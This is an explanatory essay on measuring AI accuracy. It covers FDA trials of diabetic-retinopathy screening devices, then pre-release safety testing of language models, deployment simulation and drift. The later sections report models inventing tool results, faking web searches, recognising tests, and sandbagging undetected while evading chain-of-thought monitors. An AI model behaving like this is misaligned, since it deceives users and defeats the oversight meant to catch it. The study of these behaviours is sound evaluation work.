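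FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends testing a diagnostic on the kind of people it is meant for. The AI diagnostic system IDx-DR is for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Ten primary care clinics enrolled 900 such people in its trial between January and July 2017 (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, 2018). The trial excluded anyone with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision. The staff who photographed participants' eyes had never done so before and received four hours of training.

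The guidance also calls for a reference standard independent of the new test's result. After IDx-DR produced its result, a certified photographer took a second set of pictures with a different camera. These covered more than twice as much of the retina and also showed depth. Three expert readers at a center in Wisconsin graded them without knowing IDx-DR's result, and the majority grade served as the reference standard. A patient counted as positive if either eye had more than mild retinopathy or a swelling called macular edema.

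IDx, the device's maker, paid for the trial and is listed among the authors' affiliations. To limit the company's influence, an outside contractor locked the software and its threshold before the trial and denied IDx access to the system and the results until the data were final.

Partway through, the clinics enriched the sample by looking for people with poorly controlled blood sugar, who are more likely to have retinopathy.

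### What the trial showed

IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people with the disease and did not flag 556 of the 621 people without it. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and its specificity was 90.7% (95% interval 88.3% to 92.7%).

Abràmoff and colleagues say that these results exceeded endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. For sensitivity, only the estimate did, since the interval reaches well below 85%. The paper's methods section explains how the trial could still succeed. The null values, which the results had to rule out, were 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. The 85% and 82.5% were the alternative values, the performance the designers assumed when they worked out how many people they needed. A standard formula gives the sample size for a null value p₀ and an alternative p₁:

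n = ((1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

Here z is 1.04 for an 85% chance of success and 1.28 for a 90% chance. With 75% and 85%, and an 85% chance of success, the formula gives 149 people with the disease, which matches the trial's plan.

The trial therefore showed that IDx-DR catches more than 75% of cases, and probably at least 82%. It did not show that the figure is above 85%. If the true sensitivity were 85%, the device would catch 173 or more of 198 cases in about one in five trials of this size. Even if the true sensitivity is 87.2%, a trial would need about 2,000 people with the disease to have an 80% chance of showing that it is above 85%. In effect, the error limit was 25% of cases missed, although a reader of the abstract might think it was 15%.

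Whether that limit is acceptable depends on who the missed patients are and what happens to them. IDx-DR flagged everyone with the more severe grades of retinopathy, including all 16 people with the most advanced form. In a summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, FDA argues that the disease progresses slowly and that later screenings offer more chances to catch it. That is reasonable for patients who come back, but the device exists because so many people skip their exams. A false positive only leads to an eye exam that doctors recommend every year anyway.

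Human performance also provides some support. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, as defined by the same grading scale. The comparison is rough because they examined different patients.

In an earlier laboratory test, an almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute part of the ten-point drop in the trial to photographs taken by newly trained clinic staff. Another part probably comes from the trial's better reference standard. In the laboratory, the experts had graded the same flat images that the software analyzed, so they could miss the same disease. The trial's reference standard was still incomplete. Separate scans found swelling at the center of the retina in 19 people, but the expert readers had seen it in the photographs of only six. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19.

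### Unreadable and ungraded photographs

Of the 892 people who completed the trial, 73 are missing from the main results. IDx-DR could not read the photographs of 33 of them, ten of whom had the disease. If these ten count as misses, the sensitivity falls to 83%, with a lower bound of about 77%, still above 75%. But under the instructions, clinics should retest such patients or refer them to a specialist. If the clinics referred all 33, the sensitivity would be 88% and the specificity 86%.

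The other 40 had no completed grading from the reading center. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which every missing grade contradicted IDx-DR. The sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a reported interval of 76.7% to 84.2%. That interval looks too narrow, because it is narrower than the one for the main result even though the worst case adds at most 40 people with the disease. An ordinary calculation puts the lower end at about 75%, right at the limit. If the ten unreadable cases also count as misses, the lower end drops to about 71% and the trial fails, though it is unlikely that all of these cases would go against the device.

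### What a flag means in an ordinary clinic

The paper reports a base rate of 23.8%, although 198 of 819 is 24.2%. It describes the sample as representative, but that rate includes the people recruited for their high blood sugar. Among the other 500 people, 97 (19.4%) had the disease. The next table applies the predictive value formula to 1,000 people at several base rates, using the trial's adjusted sensitivity and specificity.

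| Base rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.8% (trial, as published) | 208 | 71 | 30 | 75% |
| 19.4% (trial, without the extra recruitment) | 169 | 75 | 25 | 69% |
| 12.3% (a later study of another device) | 107 | 82 | 16 | 57% |
| 5% (hypothetical clinic) | 44 | 88 | 6 | 33% |

A clinic where 5% of patients have the disease would therefore refer two healthy people for every person who has it. It would also miss fewer people, because fewer of its patients would have the disease.

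### Three studies of a competing device

AEYE-DS does the same job as IDx-DR but usually needs only one photograph per eye. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of the device. Some of the paper's authors work for AEYE Health, which makes it. As in the IDx-DR trial, beginners took the photographs and an independent reading center supplied the reference standard.

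| | AEYE-1 | AEYE-2 | AEYE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Desktop | Handheld | Handheld |
| Participants | 517 | 317 | 362 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 93% (83–97%) | 92% (79–97%) | 93% (80–97%) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 91% (88–94%) | 94% (90–96%) | 89% (85–92%) |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 68% | 53% |

The paper's title mentions over 1,200 patients, but the 317 people in AEYE-2 had also taken part in AEYE-1, so the studies involved only about 900 different people. AEYE-2 is useful for testing another camera, but it provides little evidence about whether the result holds in new patients.

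AEYE-1 set stricter limits than the IDx-DR trial. The lower confidence bounds had to exceed 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, and they were 83.3% and 88.2%. Only 57 participants had the disease, and AEYE-DS missed four of them. A fifth miss would have lowered the sensitivity bound to about 81%, below the limit. In both handheld studies, the sensitivity estimate exceeded 82% but the lower bound did not.

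Dvey-Aharon and colleagues present AEYE-DS as more sensitive than IDx-DR. AEYE-DS detected 53 of 57 cases and IDx-DR detected 173 of 198, but that difference could easily be chance, and the two devices were tested on different patients. There is better evidence that AEYE-DS can read more photographs, since it produced a result for over 99% of patients, compared with 96% for IDx-DR.

A version of a device could still reach the market after missing a preset limit. AEYE-1 also tested AEYE-DS with two photographs per eye, and the lower bound for specificity was 85.2%, below the required 87%. In its summary, reproduced by Innolitics, the company argued that slightly higher sensitivity justified the extra referrals. The FDA cleared the device with instructions that permit both versions. The company's argument is reasonable, but a limit provides less protection if a company can argue for an exception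 after seeing the result.

### Clearance by equivalence

IDx-DR went through FDA's De Novo route, for new kinds of devices with low to moderate risk. Most AI devices use the 510(k) route instead, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The strictest route, premarket approval, is mainly for high-risk devices. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 691 AI devices that FDA had cleared by July 2023. Of these, 668 had used 510(k), 20 De Novo and three premarket approval.

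IDx-DR was the predicate for the first AEYE-DS, which was the predicate for the handheld version that FDA (2024) cleared. Both AEYE-DS applications included new clinical studies. When FDA authorized IDx-DR, it set requirements for later retinal software of the same type, including clinical data gathered under the expected conditions of use, confidence intervals, and tests of how results vary between operators and cameras.

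But the clinical data can be old. In 2022, FDA cleared a new version of IDx-DR after its maker re-analyzed data from the 2017 trial, according to another summary from Innolitics. Re-analysis is cheap and lets developers compare two versions directly on the same patients, but it cannot show whether patients or photographs have changed since 2017. And if developers test version after version on the same data, they may gradually fit the software to those patients.

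Critics of 510(k) worry about long chains of predicates. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue that a device with little evidence can become the predicate for another, which then also lacks evidence. Performance could also decline along the chain. If each device could be two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate (a hypothetical margin), the fifth could be eight points less sensitive than the first, even though every comparison had found the two devices equivalent. The main argument for 510(k) is that requiring a full trial for every small revision would be expensive and delay improvements.

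In its guidance, the FDA warns against treating agreement with an older device as accuracy, because "Two tests could agree and both be wrong." If a maker compares its device only with a predicate that is not a reference standard, it should report "positive percent agreement" instead of sensitivity. To avoid applying the reference standard to every patient, the maker can run both devices on all of them, then apply the reference standard wherever the devices disagree and to a random sample of the cases where they agree. The maker then needs to weight the results, because disagreements are over-represented among the cases checked against the reference standard.

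### What the public record contains

Lin and colleagues surveyed 691 devices, and only 323 (46.7%) had a public summary that gave a sample size. The median sample size was 300, and the middle half ranged from 135 to 700. Just 24% of summaries reported sensitivity, and 6% reported positive predictive value. Of the 305 summaries that reported when the data were collected, 252 relied only on existing data.

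These figures cover only public information, and FDA may have received more. The list also includes scanners and other equipment for which sensitivity may be meaningless. Still, 300 cases can be too few for a diagnostic device. At AEYE-1's base rate, 300 cases would include about 37 people with the disease. If the software caught 32 of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 86%, with a confidence interval of 72% to 94%.

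An accurate diagnosis helps patients only if it leads to better care. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of the 1,357 AI devices that FDA had authorized by December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 devices, and only three of those trials had a main outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The search relied partly on links in FDA's summaries, so it may have missed some trials. The IDx-DR trial measured accuracy but did not follow patients to find out whether those the device flagged saw a specialist or kept more of their sight.

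### Missing validation and recalls

If weak testing lets bad devices through, less tested devices should be recalled more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* by matching 950 AI devices with FDA's recall database. Sixty of the devices had at least one recall. After adjusting for manufacturer type, clearance period and medical specialty, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for those with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for those from private ones.

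*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall. Recalls affected 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but the evidence of a link was much weaker in a model that accounted for other differences between devices. For a typical device with no reported problems, the model estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around each estimate was far larger than the gap between them. When information about a study was missing, the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly recalls occur, was 1.39, with an interval of 0.84 to 3.52. Since the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no increase in risk. The paper counts this result as an increased risk because it requires only an 80% probability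 that the ratio is above 1.

Hardware is one likely reason for the raw difference. Devices that combine software with equipment had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. Equipment can overheat or break, and if its makers are also less likely to run clinical studies, missing studies will be correlated with recalls even if studies don't prevent them. However, the model may have adjusted for too much. It adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers had reported after approval, and poor validation could cause recalls by failing to catch such problems before approval.

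The two papers also don't independently confirm each other, because both draw on FDA's list of AI devices and on much the same recalls. Lee and colleagues relied on public reports of validation and left out software updates that weren't labeled as recalls. Recalls are also a poor measure of diagnostic accuracy, since software that misses 30% of cases may never be recalled if nobody notices. The studies justify closer attention to devices without clinical evidence, but they don't establish that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective tests or granting clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data.

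### Sample sizes for clinical prediction models

Many medical systems predict a patient's risk instead of diagnosing a disease. Researchers long used a rule of thumb for validating such models on new patients, and some still do: at least 100 people who have the predicted outcome and 100 who don't. *Development and internal-external validation of a risk prediction model for acute pain*, a 2026 study of liver cancer patients, used the rule to set its sample size at 400, since a quarter of the patients were expected to have significant pain. A *Tutorial* on clinical prediction research likewise advises against validation with fewer than 100 outcomes.

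Newer advice is to calculate the number for each model from the precision the researchers want. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, set out how to do this for validation studies, and Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, cover models that classify people at a threshold. For sensitivity, a simple version of the calculation is:

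n = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (margin² × base rate)

To estimate a sensitivity of about 87% to within five percentage points, researchers need 174 people with the disease. That means about 1,400 participants at AEYE-1's base rate of 12.3%, and about 3,500 at a base rate of 5%. AEYE-1 could pass its test with only 57 positive cases because showing that sensitivity exceeds 82% takes fewer cases than estimating it to within five points, provided the true figure is well above 82%.

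Models that output a probability need even larger samples, because researchers also have to check calibration, meaning whether about 10% of the people given a 10% risk go on to have the outcome. *Development and external validation of the eFalls tool* describes a model that predicts which older adults will need hospital care for a fall or fracture. Validating it required at least 10,882 people, 523 of whom had such an event. This was easy because the researchers had health records for 81,685 people, but it would have been much harder if experts had needed to photograph and grade every patient's eyes.

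## How language models are tested before release

A general-purpose language model has to respond to almost anything people type, whereas a medical device usually does one job for one kind of patient. Before releasing a new model, the developer gives it a set of test prompts and counts the harmful or dishonest responses. The set typically contains hundreds or thousands of prompts, while the model may receive billions after release.

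### Failures too rare for the test set

If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million uses, 1,000 test prompts have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, even if they are a random sample of real use. In a billion uses, the model would give about 1,000 dangerous answers. By the zero-error rule, testers would need about three million error-free responses to rule out a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence.

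Developers can find more failures by choosing prompts that are likely to cause them, but the resulting failure rate applies only to prompts of that kind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries, so a model could pass such a test and still fail often in ordinary use. The comparison doesn't cover people trying to misuse a model, whose requests may look much more like the test sets.

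### What a clean result can prove

A clean result is a test in which the model produces no harmful responses. To work out how much it should change someone's mind, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares two hypotheses about the model's harm rate, one twice as high as the other. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. For n independent prompts:

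likelihood ratio = ((1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate))^n

A ratio of 1 means the result favors neither rate, and a ratio near 0 strongly favors the lower rate. The table shows two examples for 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench. It also gives the evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the higher rate is true.

| Harm rates compared | Chance of a clean result at the higher rate | Chance of a clean result at the lower rate | Likelihood ratio | Evidence |
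|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 3.78 bits |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 0.375 bits |

If the two rates are considered equally likely at the start, a clean result lowers the probability of the higher one from 50% to 7% in the first example, and to 44% in the second. So the same 520 responses are good evidence against a harm rate of 1% but almost no evidence against one of 0.1%. Even in the first example, a model with the lower rate would produce a clean result only 7% of the time, so its developer can't count on getting this evidence.

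Solving for n gives the number of clean responses needed to bring the likelihood ratio down to a chosen target:

n = ln(target) / ln((1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate))

When the rates are small, the number of prompts needed is close to −ln(target) / (higher rate − lower rate). A target of 0.1 makes the higher rate ten times less likely relative to the lower one. Reaching that target takes 458 prompts if the higher rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1%, and about 4.6 million if it is one in a million.

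The target should depend on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one needlessly. If it is L times as bad, the target is 1 / (L × the initial odds that the model is unsafe). With even odds and an L of 100, the target is 0.01, which requires 915 prompts to test for a 1% harm rate and 9,204 for a 0.1% rate.

The paper also argues that at harm rates above about 0.13%, a clean result from 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful response. This is true but less surprising than it sounds, because a single harmful response can also favor the lower rate. In the 1% example, you would expect about five harmful responses at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower one, so finding only one points to the lower rate. In the 0.1% example, a single harmful response is 1.5 times as probable at the higher rate, which is modest evidence against the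 model.

Showing that a new model is safer than an old one is harder still, because both models' failure rates are uncertain. A test with 520 prompts per model has only a 23% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,700 prompts per model.

All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent trials. If the 520 prompts came from templates with 25 variations each, and the responses were as correlated as in the earlier example of clustered prompts, the prompts would provide only as much evidence as about 150 independent ones. The evidence against a 1% harm rate would then shrink from a factor of 14 to about two.

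The rate of harmful responses also depends on whether each trial is a prompt or a response, and the rate per response is the one that matters to users. In the model card for Claude 2, an early model, Anthropic reported that it gave a response rated more harmful than a standard refusal in four of 328 cases. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of these were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the rate per response could have been anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

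### More discriminating tests

A developer can learn more from fewer trials by using tests that safe and unsafe models pass at very different rates. Suppose experts who try to make a model misbehave succeed with 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If they fail, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. Getting that much evidence from ordinary prompts in the 0.1% example would take about 4,400 clean responses.

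To interpret a failed attempt, the developer needs to know the team's success rates against both unsafe and safe models. If a team with a high success rate against unsafe models also succeeded against 85% of safe ones, a failed attempt would shift the odds that the model is safe by a factor of only 1.5. The developer can measure the first rate by trying the method on a model known to be unsafe. The second is harder to measure because someone must first establish that another model is acceptably safe.

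When a team tries 100 prompts and learns from each one, the attempts count as one trial because they aren't independent. An independent second trial would need different people, or at least a fresh start.

### Forecasting rare failures from small probabilities

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe response 999 times may get a harmful one the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this randomness to study failures that a test never produced. It measures each query's failure probability, the chance that a response shows the unwanted behavior, and uses the largest probabilities in a small test to forecast the largest among many more queries.

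The forecast relies on statistical theory, which suggests that the largest values in many kinds of data follow a simple pattern called a Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues convert each failure probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare a score that high is among the queries. If the points lie roughly on a straight line, the researchers extend the line to predict the highest score among a larger number of queries. On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor.

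For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest query has a failure probability of 0.1% and the tenth riskiest has one of 0.01%. The tenth riskiest marks the top 1%, so it indicates what to expect from the riskiest of 100 queries. In this example, ten times as many queries means a highest failure probability ten times as large. The table extends this pattern using these two points instead of a line fitted through ten.

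| Number of queries | −ln p | Failure probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5.4% |

A developer may also want to know the chance of at least one failure across all queries. This can be high even if no single query is very risky. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

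In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested four Anthropic models on queries about dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the riskiest of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, rising to 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one power of ten, the others must have been off by an average of at least 3.5, a factor of more than 3,000. But most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is usually tiny, so even a very large relative error might be small in absolute terms. In a smaller and more realistic experiment that sampled whole responses, forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they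 correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would fail more than half the time.

The method underestimated the risk in 34% of the main forecasts. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, underestimated it in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates when deciding whether to release a model.

Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same source, so their forecasts account for growth in the number of queries but not for new kinds of query. They also fit their line to only ten data points, and a different test set could give a different line. In their experiments, they extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would span six, and it would be hard to check before release.

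### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its test prompts match real use by taking them from ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations, with identifying information removed, delete everything after each message, and have the new model write the next response. An automated audit searches these responses for new kinds of misbehavior, and a language model counts the known kinds. The resulting rates are forecasts of how often misbehavior will occur after release, and OpenAI can check them by running the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

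The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts may not apply to the excluded conversations.

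The main test concerned GPT-5.4. The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team improved the simulation and registered its final forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How accurate the simulation was

OpenAI had a set of difficult conversations that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues checked whether this set or the simulation better predicted which kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult conversations did so in seven (54%).

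Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult conversations concerned extremism. No version of the model produced extremist content in that test, so the test predicted no change each time. In real use, the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6.

Only four of the 13 cases came from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecasts. The simulation was right in all four, and the difficult conversations were right in two. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change a lot. Across changes of every size in the same nine categories, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult conversations in 16.

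Predicting the rates themselves was harder. The obvious comparison is a forecast of no change, which assumes each behavior will be as common with the new model as with the old one. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual (the no-change forecast) | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
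| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning treats as false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation beat the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on average (p = 0.66). It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. Splitting the categories this way favors the simulation, because a no-change forecast is bound to do badly where rates changed a lot.

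The April forecasts originally looked better, with a p-value of 0.20. After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found that they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate for false claims as 74 instead of 268, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. They also found an error in the rates predicted from the difficult conversations. After correction, the simulation still predicted rates better than the no-change forecast and the difficult conversations did (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't count this as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the results.

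The largest miss was on what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, the last row of the table. The simulation forecast a sharp fall, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 redo its own conversations. The simulated and real rates should then match, so any gap beyond chance must come from the simulation. These gaps explained most of the largest errors. Without them, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the system it used to generate responses differed from the one behind ChatGPT, and has since fixed this.

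### New, rare and complicated failures

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The team's audit found it in a simulated release of that model, so OpenAI could have discovered it before the actual release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behavior was fairly common. In about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, the audit found no new kind of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues conclude that none was more common than about 1 in 35,000 responses, assuming the audit would detect any new kind with at least ten examples.

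Simulating deployment with old conversations is no better than other random samples at finding very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 and says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A behavior that occurs at that rate would appear once on average in a sample of 200,000 messages, and 37% of such samples would not contain it at all. Williams and colleagues suggest using stratified samples for very rare failures, but these won't find a failure that depends on a feature that wasn't available in the old conversations.

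Models that act as agents are harder to simulate because they run programs, edit files and send requests to other computers. Letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI instead used another language model to imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding tasks from its own employees, and used a third model to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. At first, the third model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of online services.

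Outside researchers can't normally see private conversations, so the team also tested forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time, which is useful to an outsider with no other data but a weak basis for approving a release.

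### Models that recognize tests

A sample audit relies on the system treating the audited cases like any others. A language model may not do this if it has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes when someone is testing it. It might then behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately hide an ability.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary conversations but in only 0.2% of conversations it recognizes as tests, and it recognizes 90% of test prompts. The measured rate will be 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2%, or 0.38%, about a fifth of the rate in ordinary use.

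Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. Two rely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model writes that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
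| The model reasons about how others will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.8% to 76% |

The simulated conversations were much closer to the real ones. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, and the other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Many of the traditional tests were easy to recognize from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

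The first measure shows that a model can recognize a test when asked, but not that it does so unprompted or behaves differently as a result. The other two come closer to showing this, but they miss anything the model doesn't write down. Monitors judged that this kind of reasoning had affected the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the simulations. That is a reason to distrust a low failure rate in the alignment tests, although it doesn't show how far off the rate is.

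### Results from later models

OpenAI now uses the simulation in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. For GPT-5.5, it replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate rates of disallowed content. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that nobody could fairly check those estimates afterwards because it had changed the simulation too much.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that faults common to both would partly cancel out. OpenAI forecast about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with only two statistically significant changes. Sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and harmful mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for multiple comparisons, so about one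 in ten categories with no real change could appear to have one. Sexual content is also the only one of the nine categories for which the earlier simulations predicted the wrong direction of change in all three releases.

The simulation had improved. When GPT-5.5 redid its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. This measures the simulation's faithfulness, but the error of a real forecast also depends on how users' conversations change. The GPT-5.6 forecasts cover only disallowed content, so they don't show whether the improved simulation would have predicted the rise in calculator hacking.

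OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if the tasks were independent and the monitors caught every failure, a type of failure that never appeared could still occur about once in 18,000 tasks. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

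There are similar findings for models other than GPT-5.2. The trade publication Forkast reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its grading or monitoring more often than GPT-5.5 in tests and training tasks. Forkast also reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from Astra when the model reasoned at length. This figure isn't comparable with those for GPT-5.2 because the tests were different.

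Astra is also less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its chain of thought. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors noticing. OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and found that Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But graders have to read the model's reasoning to measure several of the simulation's categories of behavior. If a model stops writing down what it is doing, the measured rate of those behaviors can fall even though the actual rate hasn't.

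## How accuracy changes after approval while the system stays the same

An audit measures a system's error rate on cases from one period. If later cases differ, the error rate can change even though the software and its threshold have not. In hospitals, error rates have sometimes changed within months, while other systems have stayed about as accurate for years.

### Three kinds of drift

Suppose a bank's classifier flags every payment to a recipient the customer has never paid before. Out of 10,000 payments, 160 go to new recipients, and 80 of those are fraudulent. Of the other 9,840 payments, 20 are fraudulent.

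The mix of cases can change, which researchers call covariate shift. Payments to new recipients might become twice as common, while the fraud rate for each kind of payment stays the same. The base rate can also change, which is label shift. Fraud might fall by half, while fraudsters and honest customers each remain as likely to pay new recipients as before. The relation between a case's features and the truth can also change, which is concept drift. Fraudsters might learn to route money through recipients the customer already knows, so that only 40 of the 100 frauds go to new ones. Everything else stays equal if honest customers make 120 payments to new recipients instead of 80.

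| | Flags | Frauds | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the audit | 160 | 100 | 80% | 99.2% | 50% | 100 |
| Changed mix | 320 | 180 | 89% | 98.4% | 50% | 180 |
| Changed base rate | 120 | 50 | 80% | 99.2% | 33% | 90 |
| Changed relation | 160 | 100 | 40% | 98.8% | 25% | 180 |

When fraud becomes rarer, flags become less reliable, although the bank makes fewer wrong decisions in total. When the mix of cases changes, flags are as reliable as before, but the bank makes nearly twice as many wrong decisions. Flags stay reliable in the second case only because this classifier uses a single feature. With many features, the mix among flagged cases could change too.

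Real drift often combines these changes, and the terms vary. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), for example, uses "drift" only for a changed relation.

### Declines and stability in deployed systems

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm called CAN to estimate patients' risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. Its developers trained it on records from 2016, and it went into use in January 2019. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the original formula to 27.8 million yearly records of 7.2 million veterans. No measure of accuracy changed significantly between 2016 and 2018. Between 2016 and 2020, the positive predictive value of a high-risk flag fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, adding about 18,000 false positives in 2020. Sensitivity stayed close to 48%.

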